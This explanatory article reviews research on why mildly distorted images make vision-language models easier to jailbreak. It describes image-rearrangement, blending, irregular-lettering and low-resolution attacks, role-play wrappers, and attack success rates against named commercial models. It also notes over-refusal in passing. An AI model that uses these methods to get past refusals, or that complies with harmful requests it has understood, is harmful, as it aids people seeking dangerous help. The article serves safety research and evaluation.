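# Why mildly out-of-distribution inputs can make vision-language models easier to jailbreak

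## How vision-language models read images and learn to refuse

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as words. People use VLMs to read receipts, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Developers also train them to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* that jailbreaks that work through the image succeed more often when the image is slightly unusual than when it is clean or heavily distorted. They named this odd pattern the weak-OOD effect, with OOD short for "out of distribution".

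### From pixels to the first word

Most open VLMs use three components to answer questions about images: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a projector, and a language model. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives exact sizes for one such model.

The software resizes the photo so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, then cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. A photo of 560 by 560 pixels gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 patches. The vision encoder, a neural network of 32 layers, turns each patch into a vector, or list, of 1,280 numbers. The projector then combines each group of four neighbouring vectors into a single vector of 3,584 numbers, so this photo becomes 400 vectors. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the language model uses vectors of the same length for words.

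*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets out the same arrangement in symbols. With *x* for the image and *q* for the typed question:

V = E(x), Z = P(V), input = [Z ; emb(q)]

E is the encoder, P is the projector, and emb is the table that gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its vector. The semicolon means the two lists are joined end to end. The language model then handles the image vectors exactly as it handles the vectors of typed words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) also makes this point about the Qwen2.5-VL family.

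The combined list passes through the language model's 28 layers. At each layer, every position's vector takes in information from the positions before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one as the first token of the reply. The software adds that token to the list and repeats the process to get the next one. Refusals are usually recognizable from their opening words, so whether the model refuses depends a good deal on the vector at the final position just before the reply begins.

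Qwen3-VL, the successor model, also adds image information directly to the first three layers of its language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) call the three-part design mid-fusion. They chose it for Microsoft's model because early fusion, in which a single network processes patches and words together from the start, needs much more computation and data.

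The language model receives text in an image as patch vectors and has to recover the wording from them, because no step in the pipeline transcribes it. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) traced where this happens in five models by removing information at different depths and observing the effect. The text became usable within particular bands of layers, which depended on how each model joined vision to language. A request written inside a picture therefore reaches the model by a different route from the same request typed into the chat box.

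### Pretraining and safety training

The language model inside a VLM is first trained only on text. Developers therefore start by training the projector on captioned images to produce output the language model can interpret, according to *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025). They usually then unfreeze the whole model and train it on a far larger mixture of data.

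This broad early training is called pretraining. The Qwen team pretrained Qwen2.5-VL on about 4.1 trillion tokens, including captions, web documents with pictures among the text, charts, handwriting, sheet music, and synthetic and real images of text in many languages. For Qwen3-VL, they collected 30 million images of text in-house and synthesised roughly 30 million more in additional languages. A model with this pretraining has been trained on text in many conditions, including poor ones.

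Developers later fine-tune the model on example conversations, using much less data (about 2 million entries for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.2 million for Qwen3-VL). Safety training happens in this phase. In its simplest form, developers pair a harmful request with a refusal and adjust the model until the refusal becomes the likely reply. Another method is to show the model two replies and reward it for preferring the safer one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which concerns a text-only model, lists about 150,000 training rows with "refuse" as the target, making up 8.5% of the fine-tuning mix. It also reports that the tuning that lowers jailbreak success makes the model refuse more innocent requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

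Safety data with images is scarcer. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) describes VLGuard as the first supervised fine-tuning dataset for multimodal safety, and SPA-VL as a counterpart that uses preferences between replies. *VLMGuard-R1* (2025) counts 2,000 images in the VLGuard training set, 1,023 harmful and 977 safe.

Developers of complete models have disclosed somewhat larger numbers of safety examples, but the proportions are still tiny. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports 14,000 text safety examples and 9,000 image safety examples among the 30.5 million samples in the stage that first trains on all kinds of input together. Each group accounts for 0.02% of the tokens. The next stage has another 45,000 safety samples among 6 million, and a later round of reinforcement learning (training by reward) also covers safety, so these counts understate the total. *VisionPsy-Nano*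 (2026), on a small model meant to run on personal devices, reports two safety phases of 13,703 and 6,413 examples, after earlier stages with millions. Even those two figures include ordinary examples added to preserve the model's other skills. Aneja and colleagues include safety in a final stage with 3.2 million of their 68 million samples, but that stage also covers long documents and multi-image tasks, and they give no separate count for safety. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a volunteer project, lists seven categories for its 22 million instruction samples. They include reading text in images but not safety, so any refusals presumably come mostly from the language model it started with.

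A small set of safety examples can work well on inputs that resemble it. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) trained a text-only Llama model on growing numbers of safety examples. The share of unsafe replies on the study's validation set was 2.75% after 600 examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. These results don't measure coverage, which is the range of input forms for which safety training contained examples of refusal. A thousand typed questions may teach a model how to treat typed questions but not photographs of handwriting. Outsiders cannot check the coverage of most released models because, as *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) points out, the developers have not made their safety-training pipelines public.

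### Scoring the replies

Studies in this area often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully, and the refusal rate, the share that the model explicitly declines. The judge is usually a second language model that rates each reply. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and recorded an average severity score alongside the ASR.

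An ASR depends on both the judge and the rule for counting successes. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) considered automated judges too unstable and assessed 66,000 replies by hand. They also tried each request five times and counted a success if any try produced a prohibited reply. If each try has a 20% chance of success and the tries are independent, this rule gives an ASR of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. ASRs from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Comparisons between clean and altered images within the same study, under the same judge, are much more reliable.

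The refusal rate can fall without a rise in the rate of replies that violate safety policy, because some replies neither refuse nor violate it. Gong and colleagues found that one model often replied to typed questions by reporting that the image contained no information, which counts toward neither rate. A badly distorted image can also lower the refusal rate this way, when the model gives a vague or irrelevant answer to a request it can't make out.

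### Distribution shift depends on the training stage

Suppose a model has learned to read road signs from flat, well-lit photographs. Someone prints one of these photographs, crumples the paper, smooths it out and photographs it again. A person can still read the sign easily, but the creases cut across letters and cast small shadows that none of the training examples had. This difference between the inputs a model receives and the examples it learned from is called distribution shift. An input far enough from those examples is out of distribution. Shift strength is how much the input has been altered, so a few creases make a mild shift and crumpling the print into a tight ball makes a strong one.

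An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular set of examples. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) names that set explicitly. The study paired 900 harmful queries from three public collections with 900 safe ones and held back a fifth of the data as its in-distribution test. Its out-of-distribution test used 200 queries from a different collection, which are unusual only compared with the collections used for training.

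A VLM is trained in several stages on different examples, so the same photograph can be typical of the data in one stage and unusual in another. Pretraining on tens of millions of images of text very likely included creased pages, odd angles and bad lighting, but a safety set of a few thousand images may have none of these. The crumpled sign would then be in distribution for pretraining and out of distribution for safety training, so calling it "out of distribution" without naming the stage would be only half right. Zhou and colleagues consider an input's distance from the pretraining data and its distance from the safety data separately. They describe the gap between the two kinds of training as an interpretation that fits their evidence, not as a cause they have demonstrated.

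### Hidden states and linear probes

Scores record only a model's response to an altered image, so researchers examine hidden states to study how the model produced it. A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. With 400 image vectors and a ten-token question, the 28 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL produce more than 11,000 hidden states, each with 3,584 numbers, before the first word of the reply appears. Researchers often concentrate on the final position because it is the only one that can draw on the entire input and the model predicts its first word from it. Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL but could not do it with the commercial models they tested, whose owners do not expose hidden states, so evidence of this kind comes from open models.

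A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests what information the hidden states carry. The researcher collects hidden states **h** from one layer for many inputs with known labels, say harmful and harmless requests, and fits a weight for each number in the vector:

p(harmful) = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

Here **w** holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the trained probe classifies new examples correctly, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it to generate its reply. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, such as deleting the information and checking whether the output changes. *Where Vision Becomes Text* used this method to establish where image text becomes usable. A probe trained on clean images may also fail on altered ones because the hidden states have shifted,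 even if they still contain the information.

### The puzzle

Zhou and colleagues found that when a harmful request is placed in an image, its success rate typically rises as the image is first distorted and falls only later. Poorer comprehension could explain the fall, since a VLM has to work out what the request asks before it can produce a harmful answer, and creases, noise or clutter make that harder. But comprehension alone cannot easily explain the rise. The model must also fail to refuse, and mild distortion seems to interfere with a safety-trained model's refusals before it does much damage to its reading.

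## How success changes as the input is altered

In the weak-OOD effect, jailbreak success rises when the image is mildly altered and falls when it is strongly altered. Published results consistently show the fall, but the rise is less certain. Some models show it clearly and others barely or not at all, and its size depends heavily on how the request is worded.

### Three sweeps on commercial models

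In a November 2025 paper, since revised, Zhou and colleagues tested three published ways of altering a harmful image, each at several strengths, on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.6. One method cuts the image into pieces and rearranges them, another surrounds the request with unrelated pictures, and the third blends the harmful image with a different one.

For the rearranged images they used 200 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection of harmful requests with images. The ASRs were:

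| Model | Unaltered | Mild | Medium | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 60.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5% | 64.0% | 56.5% | 51.0% | 42.5% |
| Doubao-1.6 | 57.5% | 62.0% | 54.0% | 47.5% | 43.5% |

For all three models, the attack success rate (ASR) peaks when images are mildly altered, then falls below the rate for unaltered images at the strongest alteration. The judge's average severity score, which runs from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), peaks at the same mild level. At the strongest level, GPT-4.1's ASR is 8 points lower than for unaltered images, but its severity score is slightly higher (3.28 against 3.21).

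ASR also rises and then falls in the other two sweeps. With unrelated pictures around the request, GPT-4o's ASR goes from 25.5% at the lowest strength to 39.5% in the middle and 29.5% at the highest. With blended pictures, it goes from 14.5% to 26.5% and back to 15.0%. Zhou and colleagues write that all three alterations work better than the unaltered image, but their tables for these two don't include the unaltered image, so they support only the weaker claim that some strengths work better than others. The fall in the blending sweep is almost inevitable, since little of the harmful picture is left at the highest strength.

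The sample size for the blending sweep is also slightly uncertain. The paper reports 150 requests, but a 14.5% success rate would then mean 21.75 successes, which is not a whole number.

### Chance and unequal tries

With only 200 requests, some of the rise could be luck. The standard error of a difference is roughly the size of gap that sampling alone tends to produce. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n requests, it is

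SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With mild alteration, GPT-4o's attack success rate rises from 47.5% to 60.5%. With n = 200 for each rate, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so the 13-point rise is about 2.6 standard errors. GPT-4.1's rise is about 2.8 standard errors, while Doubao's, from 57.5% to 62.0%, is 0.9. If mild alteration had no effect on Doubao, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

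GPT-4o's rise has a p-value of about 0.009 on its own, but testing four altered levels gave four chances to find a high value. A standard correction for four comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.03, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. The evidence is stronger for the falls from the mild to the strongest alteration, which are 3.8 to 4.6 standard errors across the three models.

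This formula assumes the two conditions used separate samples, although both used the same requests. A paired test would usually be more sensitive, but it requires knowing how many requests switched from failure to success and how many from success to failure, and the tables give only totals. Because the three models also shared these requests, their results are not three independent confirmations.

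Differences in the number of tries per request could matter more than sampling error. The original rearrangement method makes many versions of each image and keeps the one that a toxicity model rates most harmful, whereas an unaltered image has only one version. Zhou and colleagues give a figure of 20 attempts when they discuss the resources the method needs. They say their sweeps otherwise followed the original methods, but they don't state how many versions each request received at each strength.

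If an attack counted as successful when any of several altered versions worked, the altered images had an unfair advantage because they got more tries. A second independent try would raise a 47.5% success rate to 1 − 0.525², or about 72%. Repeated tries at the same request are far from independent, but about half of that 25-point gain would be enough to produce the whole 13-point rise. This problem affects the later fall less, provided that every altered level received the same number of tries.

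### A larger sweep with one try per request

The revised paper avoids the problem with a sweep in which Zhou and colleagues wrote each request into an image and made the lettering progressively more irregular. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a single query for each of the 2,000 harmful questions in RedTeam-2K.

| | Unaltered | Mild | Medium | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 42.5% | 50.2% | 56.8% | 12.7% | 10.8% |
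| Refusal rate | 58.5% | 50.9% | 36.1% | 17.5% | 6.1% |

The rise to medium strength is 14 points, or about nine standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Strength levels are comparable only within one alteration, so the peak at "medium" here can't be compared directly with the peak at "mild" for rearranged images. The refusal rate keeps falling after the attack success rate has collapsed. At the strongest level, roughly 83% of replies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

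In the table, the refusal rate and the ASR add up to about 101% for unaltered and mildly altered images, although their definitions suggest that no reply should count toward both. Either some replies counted as both a refusal and a harmful answer, or the two rates come from different sets of replies. The discrepancy is small next to the 14-point rise.

Zhou and colleagues also repeated the sweep with unrelated pictures on RedTeam-2K. GPT-4o's ASR rose from 27.7% to 37.5%, then fell to 18.4%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 44.9% to 56.8%, then fell to 33.3%. Elsewhere, the paper reports an ASR of 48.9% for what should be the same middle setting with the same Qwen model and dataset. It doesn't explain this eight-point difference, which is more than half of Qwen's rise in the sweep.

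### Lowering the resolution

A different research group reported the largest rises in jailbreak success, using a simpler alteration. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, July 2026), Song, Han and colleagues rendered 770 harmful requests as images at nine resolutions, from illegible to sharp, and gave them to ten models.

They also asked each model to transcribe the images, to compare how well it read them with how it behaved. They describe three zones. At the lowest resolutions, the models can neither read the request nor answer it. At middle resolutions, they transcribe most of the text correctly and their ASR rises sharply. At the highest resolutions, transcription is nearly perfect and the ASR is low again. The table gives each model's ASR for typed requests, its ASR for images at the resolution where its ASR for images was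 highest, and the share of characters it transcribed correctly at that resolution.

| Model | ASR, typed | ASR, worst resolution | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 69.7% | 96.7% |
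| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 67.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.7% | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 66.7% | 95.5% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% | 91.1% |

The most striking case is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave harmful answers to none of the typed requests but to 42.9% of those in images at its worst resolution. It could still transcribe 92% of the characters in those images. The text was harder for a conventional text-recognition program, which got only 67.7% of the characters right at these resolutions.

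Song and colleagues picked each model's worst resolution, the one with the highest ASR, after seeing the results, and the ten models had four different worst resolutions. Picking the highest of nine noisy measurements exaggerates the peak, but this should add no more than about 3 points, because the standard error of a single ASR is at most 1.8 points with 770 requests. That matters for Intern-S1, whose ASR rose by 4 points, but hardly at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Picking a separate resolution for each model has a bigger effect on how far the result generalises, because a single resolution fixed in advance would produce smaller rises on some models.

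The comparison with typed requests also mixes two changes, from text to image and from sharp to degraded. Separating them requires results for sharp images, which Song and colleagues give for two models. Doubao's ASR rose from about 5% for sharp images to 47.1% for degraded ones, and Qwen3-VL's rose from 35.1% to 67.4%, so degradation itself causes a large rise in both models. In a further test with requests in Chinese, the ASR on three models was between 21 and 54 points higher at the worst resolution than for sharp images.

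All of these requests came inside a role-play wrapper, a fictional framing that makes a model more likely to go along with a harmful request. Song and colleagues ran a control without it:

| | Typed | Sharp image | Degraded image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, with wrapper | 17.3% | 5.2% | 47.1% |
| Doubao, without | 0.0% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, with wrapper | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, without | 0.0% | 3.1% | 11.7% |

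Without the wrapper, degrading the image adds 6 points on Doubao and 9 on Qwen3-VL, and roughly nine in ten harmful requests still fail. If the control used all 770 requests, these rises are 4.6 and 6.5 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be chance. They are small in absolute terms but large in relative terms, since Qwen3-VL's ASR nearly quadruples without the wrapper and only doubles with it. Song and colleagues conclude that the wrapper amplifies an existing weakness. The figures fit that reading, but they also mean that most of the headline numbers depend on combining the wrapper with degradation.

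Other kinds of damage also raise the ASR. Song and colleagues tried six, including noise, distortion and covering parts of the text, and all six raised the ASR above the baselines of 3.5% on Doubao and 8.1% on Qwen3-VL. One raised it to 46.9% on Doubao and 64.9% on Qwen3-VL, similar to the large increases in the resolution sweep. The other five had smaller effects, with ASRs between 9.5% and 13.8% on Doubao and between 11.8% and 17.8% on Qwen3-VL.

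### Models and alterations that show little or no rise

In the first version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues said their results verified that the effect was universal. In the revised version, they call it conditional, partly because of an experiment on LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM. They compared four variants of the model on 168 requests, each with a clean and an altered image. Mild alteration raised the success rate on the variant with extra safety training but mostly lowered it on the standard variants.

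The standard variants already answered many of the clean requests harmfully, so altering the input could remove few refusals and could still make the request harder to understand. Intern-S1's small rise in the resolution study fits this account, since the model already complied with 90.8% of the typed requests. The effect is therefore hard to detect in a model that seldom refuses. The type of alteration also matters, as Zhou and colleagues found that rotating the image had little effect.

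A study from the networking company Cisco appears to contradict the effect altogether. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, wrote 1,000 harmful requests into images at twelve text sizes and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen3-VL. For the three commercial models, they switched off the provider's separate safety filters. They then measured how far each image had moved from its source text, using an embedding model, which converts images and text into vectors that can be compared directly. For a request *p* and its image *I*, the distance is

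d(p, I) = ‖ v(I)/‖v(I)‖ − t(p)/‖t(p)‖ ‖

where v(I) is the image's vector and t(p) is the text's. Scaling both to length 1 means that only their directions count.

Success fell as distance increased. The correlation *r*, which is −1 when points lie exactly on a falling line and 0 when there is no linear relationship, ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 across the four target models and two embedding models. This seems to rule out a rise in success at mild strength.

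But each correlation is calculated from only twelve points, one for each text size, and most of the trend comes from text that the models could barely read. Claude's ASR is 1.2% at the smallest size, 10.5% at the next and 21.6% at the third, and then stays between 16.4% and 18.8%. Without the two smallest sizes, *r* recalculated from the published averages for one embedding model is about +0.2 for GPT-4o, +0.8 for Claude, −0.1 for Mistral and −0.6 for Qwen3-VL. The signs are the same for the other embedding model. Ten points are too few to draw firm conclusions from these values, but they show that the strong negative correlation mainly reflects the difference between illegible and legible text. Claude's results also contain a slight hump of the kind that the weak-OOD effect predicts.

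Balakrishnan and colleagues provide stronger counter-evidence in a second experiment, where they kept the text at a legible size and altered the image in nine ways. No alteration raised any model's ASR by more than about 2 points over the unaltered image, and several lowered it sharply. GPT-4o's result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that mild alteration helps, because its ASR on unaltered images was only 6.0%, leaving many failed requests that mild alteration might have turned into successes.

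Differences in the requests may explain part of the conflict with the resolution study. Balakrishnan and colleagues used requests that already contained text designed to defeat a model's refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 46.6% of them harmfully when they were typed, compared with none of the typed requests used by Song and colleagues. Putting them in an image lowered Claude's ASR, presumably because some of that text works only when typed. Images raised the same model's ASR in one study and lowered it in the other, so their effect doesn't depend on the model alone.

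Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested one condition twice, which gives a rough idea of how much an ASR can vary between runs. For unaltered images at the same text size, Qwen3-VL's ASR was 48.2% in one experiment and 43.4% in the other. This 4.8-point gap, from 1,000 requests, is larger than both the whole rise on Doubao in the rearrangement sweep and the hump in Claude's ASR.

In a follow-up post, Cisco researchers looked at why strongly altered images fail. They chose 50 requests that succeeded as typed text on both GPT-4o and Claude but failed as degraded images. With very small text, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of the requests and refused 10. With heavy blur, Claude returned an empty reply to 39. Failure to read the text therefore explains much, but not all, of the drop in success under strong alteration. Some strong alterations leave the model able to recognise a harmful request and decline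 it. When the researchers turned the image on its side, GPT-4o refused 28 requests and failed to read only 12.

### What judges count as a success

A lenient judge could account for part of the rise. If mild alteration only made a model give vague, useless answers instead of refusing, a judge that counts any cooperative reply as a success would still record a higher ASR.

In *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity* (August 2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues argued that judges often accept such answers. In one example, a model asked for help spying on someone replied by describing the legal and ethical problems of unauthorised access, and the judge still recorded a successful jailbreak. They also found that some methods split a request into parts so remote from its purpose that the model answered only the innocent ones.

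Li and colleagues proposed scoring each attempt on four measures. The two input measures are how close the input stays to the original request and how far the finished image departs from it, judged from a second model's summary of the image. The two output measures are how harmful the reply is and how often the model refuses. They say that inputs that stay close to the request draw more refusals, while inputs that depart too far avoid refusal but lose the harmful content. This matches the two sides of the weak-OOD curve, but the correlations behind it are weak. For the existing method they examined, closeness to the request had a correlation of only 0.11 with harmfulness and almost none with refusal.

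Their harmfulness score has a problem of its own. It starts from a moderation tool that rates a text from 0 to 1 in eleven categories of harm. With **h**ᵣ for the ratings of the reply and **h**₀ for those of the original request, the score is

HS = ½ max(**h**ᵣ) + ½ Σ|**h**ᵣ − **h**₀|

Li and colleagues intend the second term to reward replies that match the request's type of harm, but as printed it grows when the two differ. For a request rated 0.9 in one category and 0 in the rest, a completely harmless reply scores 0.45 (0 + 0.45), the same as a reply whose ratings exactly match the request's (0.45 + 0). Their examples support their criticism of other judges, but this score isn't a reliable replacement.

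The main studies differ in how strictly they define a successful jailbreak. Balakrishnan and colleagues told their judge to count a reply as a success if it contained any information that could help someone with harmful intent, even alongside warnings. Song and colleagues used three language models as judges and called in a human when the models disagreed, which happened for 4.1% of replies. They also checked 200 unanimous verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. But their criteria count a reply as unsafe if it merely agrees to help with an obviously harmful request, so the high agreement shows that the judges applied the criteria consistently, not how much of the 42.9% success rate against Claude came from replies that contained anything dangerous.

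Zhou and colleagues' judge evidently did not count every non-refusal as a success, since most replies to the strongest irregular lettering were labeled neither refusals nor successes. On a set of 200 requests at their standard strength, 76.3% of the unsuccessful replies were explicit refusals. In the other 23.7%, the model did something else, such as describing the text in the image or giving a generic answer. Borderline replies of this kind are most likely to pass as successes at mild strength, where the model has understood the topic and stopped refusing. Lenient judging would therefore tend to inflate the rise in success more than the fall. Zhou and colleagues call for larger samples checked by people and for additional judges.

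### Which models the evidence covers

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest belong to the generation of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL. The results may not apply to models released in 2026, which may respond differently to altered images because of changes in their safety training.

The GPT-5 results are the most relevant of these. Zhou and colleagues gave the model rearranged images and measured the severity of its replies. Average severity rose from 1.45 for unaltered images to 2.24 at mild strength, then fell in steps to 1.73 at the strongest. The curve has the expected shape, but it stays close to 2, which means "mostly harmless" on the judge's scale. GPT-5's refusal rate was lowest at the strongest level, where it still refused 85% of requests.

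These two measurements are hard to reconcile. At mild strength GPT-5 refused at least 85% of requests, and a refusal should score 1. Even if every other reply had received the maximum of 5, the refusals would have to average about 1.8 for the overall average to reach 2.24. Either the judge scored many refusals above 1, or the two figures come from different sets of replies. The rise in severity on GPT-5 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

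The results with irregular lettering are more substantial. Zhou and colleagues fixed the strength at the level that worked best on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then used the same strength on seven other models. This avoids the objection to the resolution study, because they did not choose the strength to suit each model. On RedTeam-2K, the irregular version had a higher ASR than a standard image of the written request on all eight models. The gain was small on Qwen3-VL-8B (from 49.4% to 54.4%) and large on GPT-5 (from 6.3% to 41.8%). For the irregular version, they also had a language model reword each request beforehand, so the lettering may not account for the whole difference.

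## The view that understanding outlasts refusal

Zhou and colleagues explain the weak-OOD effect by dividing a model's handling of a harmful request into two parts. Intent recognition means identifying what the user is asking for and that it is harmful. Refusal triggering is the step from recognising a harmful request to declining it. In their account, mild alteration leaves intent recognition mostly intact but weakens refusal triggering, so the model can still interpret the request but no longer declines it. Strong alteration also damages intent recognition, and jailbreaks succeed less often.

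A jailbreak success rate that rises and then falls as inputs move further out of distribution fits this account but doesn't establish it. Establishing it also requires evidence that models still recognise harmful requests at the levels of shift where they stop refusing them.

### An earlier gap between comprehension and safety

The idea is older than the name "weak-OOD". In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency*, which came out ten months before Zhou and colleagues' paper, Shiji Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave four VLMs harmful requests with either the words or the image pieces in random order. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful request. Rearranging the image raised the average score on all four models, by 0.52 to 1.21 points. Rearranging the words raised it from 2.48 to 3.32 on LLaVA-NeXT and from 1.65 to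 3.38 on InternVL-2. Shiji Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models still understood the rearranged requests but that their safety mechanisms no longer worked on them.

They used that one score to measure both comprehension and safety. A reply that fully complies with a harmful request shows that the model understood the request and failed to refuse it. But a model could get a low score either by refusing or by misunderstanding, so the scores can't show whether the models understood rearranged requests as well as clean ones.

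They also made three random arrangements of each input and reported the highest score, which would raise the average even if rearrangement had no effect. If *m* is the average score on a single try, *p* = (*m* − 1)/4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The most that the best of three independent tries can add is

4 × [1 − (1 − *p*)³ − *p*]

This is about 1.5 points for LLaVA-NeXT, which averages 2.48, and is more than the model's whole 0.84-point rise with rearranged words. It is about 1.0 point for InternVL-2, which averages 1.65, so the extra tries can't explain all of that model's 1.73-point rise.

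Other alterations also raised the scores, by varying amounts. Shiji Zhao and colleagues speculated that an alteration can fall short by changing the meaning so much that the model no longer understands the request, or by changing so little that the model still refuses. Zhou and colleagues later expressed this trade-off as a formula.

### The success formula

Take a harmful request altered with strength *s*, and consider three events:

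- C: the model retains enough understanding of the harmful intent.
- R: the model refuses.
- H: the model gives a harmful answer that addresses the request, which counts as a success.

By definition, H can happen only if C happens and R doesn't. The chain rule of probability then gives the attack success rate A(s):

A(s) = Pr(C) × Pr(not R | C) × Pr(H | C, not R) = I(s)[1 − r(s)]q(s)

The vertical bar means "given that". I(s) is the probability that the model recognises the intent, and r(s) is the probability that it refuses a request it has understood. The last term, q(s), is response competence, the probability that the model gives a specific, on-target answer when it has understood the request and not refused it. The formula doesn't assume that recognition and refusal are independent, because r(s) covers only requests the model has understood.

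Some invented numbers show how this produces a hump:

| | I | r | q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 60% | 90% | 35% |
| Mild | 95% | 40% | 85% | 48% |
| Strong | 60% | 20% | 30% | 14% |

When inputs go from unaltered to mildly altered, the share of understood requests that the model doesn't refuse grows by half, from 40% to 60%. Recognition and competence fall by only 3% and 6% of their starting values, so success rises. When inputs go from mildly to strongly altered, the unrefused share grows by another third, but recognition falls by 37% and competence by 65%, so success falls.

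The peak follows from the same comparison of proportional changes. If all three factors are positive and change smoothly, taking the logarithm of A(s) and differentiating gives

A′/A = −r′/(1 − r) + I′/I + q′/q

A prime marks the rate of change as strength increases. Let G = −r′/(1 − r) be the proportional gain from lost refusal, and let L_I = −I′/I and L_q = −q′/q be the proportional losses of recognition and competence. Then

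A′/A = G − L_I − L_q

Success rises while G is greater than the two losses combined and falls once G is smaller. At a peak between the two extremes, G = L_I + L_q.

The same fall in refusals increases the unrefused share of requests proportionally more when a model refuses more to begin with. If one model's refusals fall from 95% to 90%, its unrefused share doubles, but if another's fall from 20% to 15%, its unrefused share grows by only about 6%. The same small loss of recognition could then leave jailbreak success higher against the first model and lower against the second. This fits the LLaVA-1.5 comparison, in which mild alteration helped mainly against the variant with extra safety training.

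Zhou and colleagues also describe the effect in terms of two thresholds. As the change to the input gets stronger, the model stops refusing a harmful request at one threshold and stops recognizing it at the other. If it stops refusing first, jailbreaks succeed between the two. For a single request, this predicts that the model will refuse at low strengths, answer at intermediate ones, and misunderstand at high ones. Published totals can't be used to test this prediction because they don't show how the response to each request changes with strength.

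The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model and any alteration, as long as researchers count the three events consistently. If success rises while recognition and competence do not, r must have fallen, but the formula doesn't show why. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and list several possible causes, including safety training on too few kinds of input, refusals that depend on finer distinctions than reading does, and a mismatch between the goals of pretraining and safety training.

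The definition of C also combines understanding what the request asks for with recognising that it is harmful. An on-target answer requires only the understanding, so a model could read a request perfectly, fail to notice the harm and answer in full. If C requires recognising the harm, this reply is a success without C, which the formula rules out. If C requires only understanding the request, the reply lowers r, but so would a reply from a model that noticed the harm and answered anyway, and only in that model has recognition of harm outlasted refusal.

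### Five strengths on Qwen2.5-VL-7B

The formula can be applied to the results of Zhou and colleagues' sweep with irregular lettering on this model. Subtracting each refusal rate from 100% gives the share of replies that were not refusals, and dividing the ASR by that share gives the number of successes per non-refusal.

| | Unaltered | Mild | Medium | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
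| Not refused | 41.5% | 49.1% | 63.9% | 82.5% | 93.9% |
| ASR | 42.5% | 50.2% | 56.8% | 12.7% | 10.8% |
| Successes per unrefused reply | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first two ratios exceed 1, which is impossible under the formula. This happens because the published refusal rates and ASRs differ slightly from what a single count would give, so all the ratios are approximate.

The figures support this account fairly well on the rising side of the curve. At medium strength, refusals and successes together make up 92.9% of requests. If the model refused only requests it had understood, it must have understood at least that share of all requests. It then refused at most 39% of the requests it understood, compared with at least 58.5% for unaltered images. The model still understood most requests but was less likely to refuse them. However, the successful answers show only that the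 model understood what the request asked for, not that it recognised the harm.

The decline is harder to interpret. Between medium and strong, the ratio falls by 83%, while Zhou and colleagues' intent score, calculated from hidden states, falls by only 9%. Either the score is insensitive to lost recognition, or lost competence causes most of the ratio's decline.

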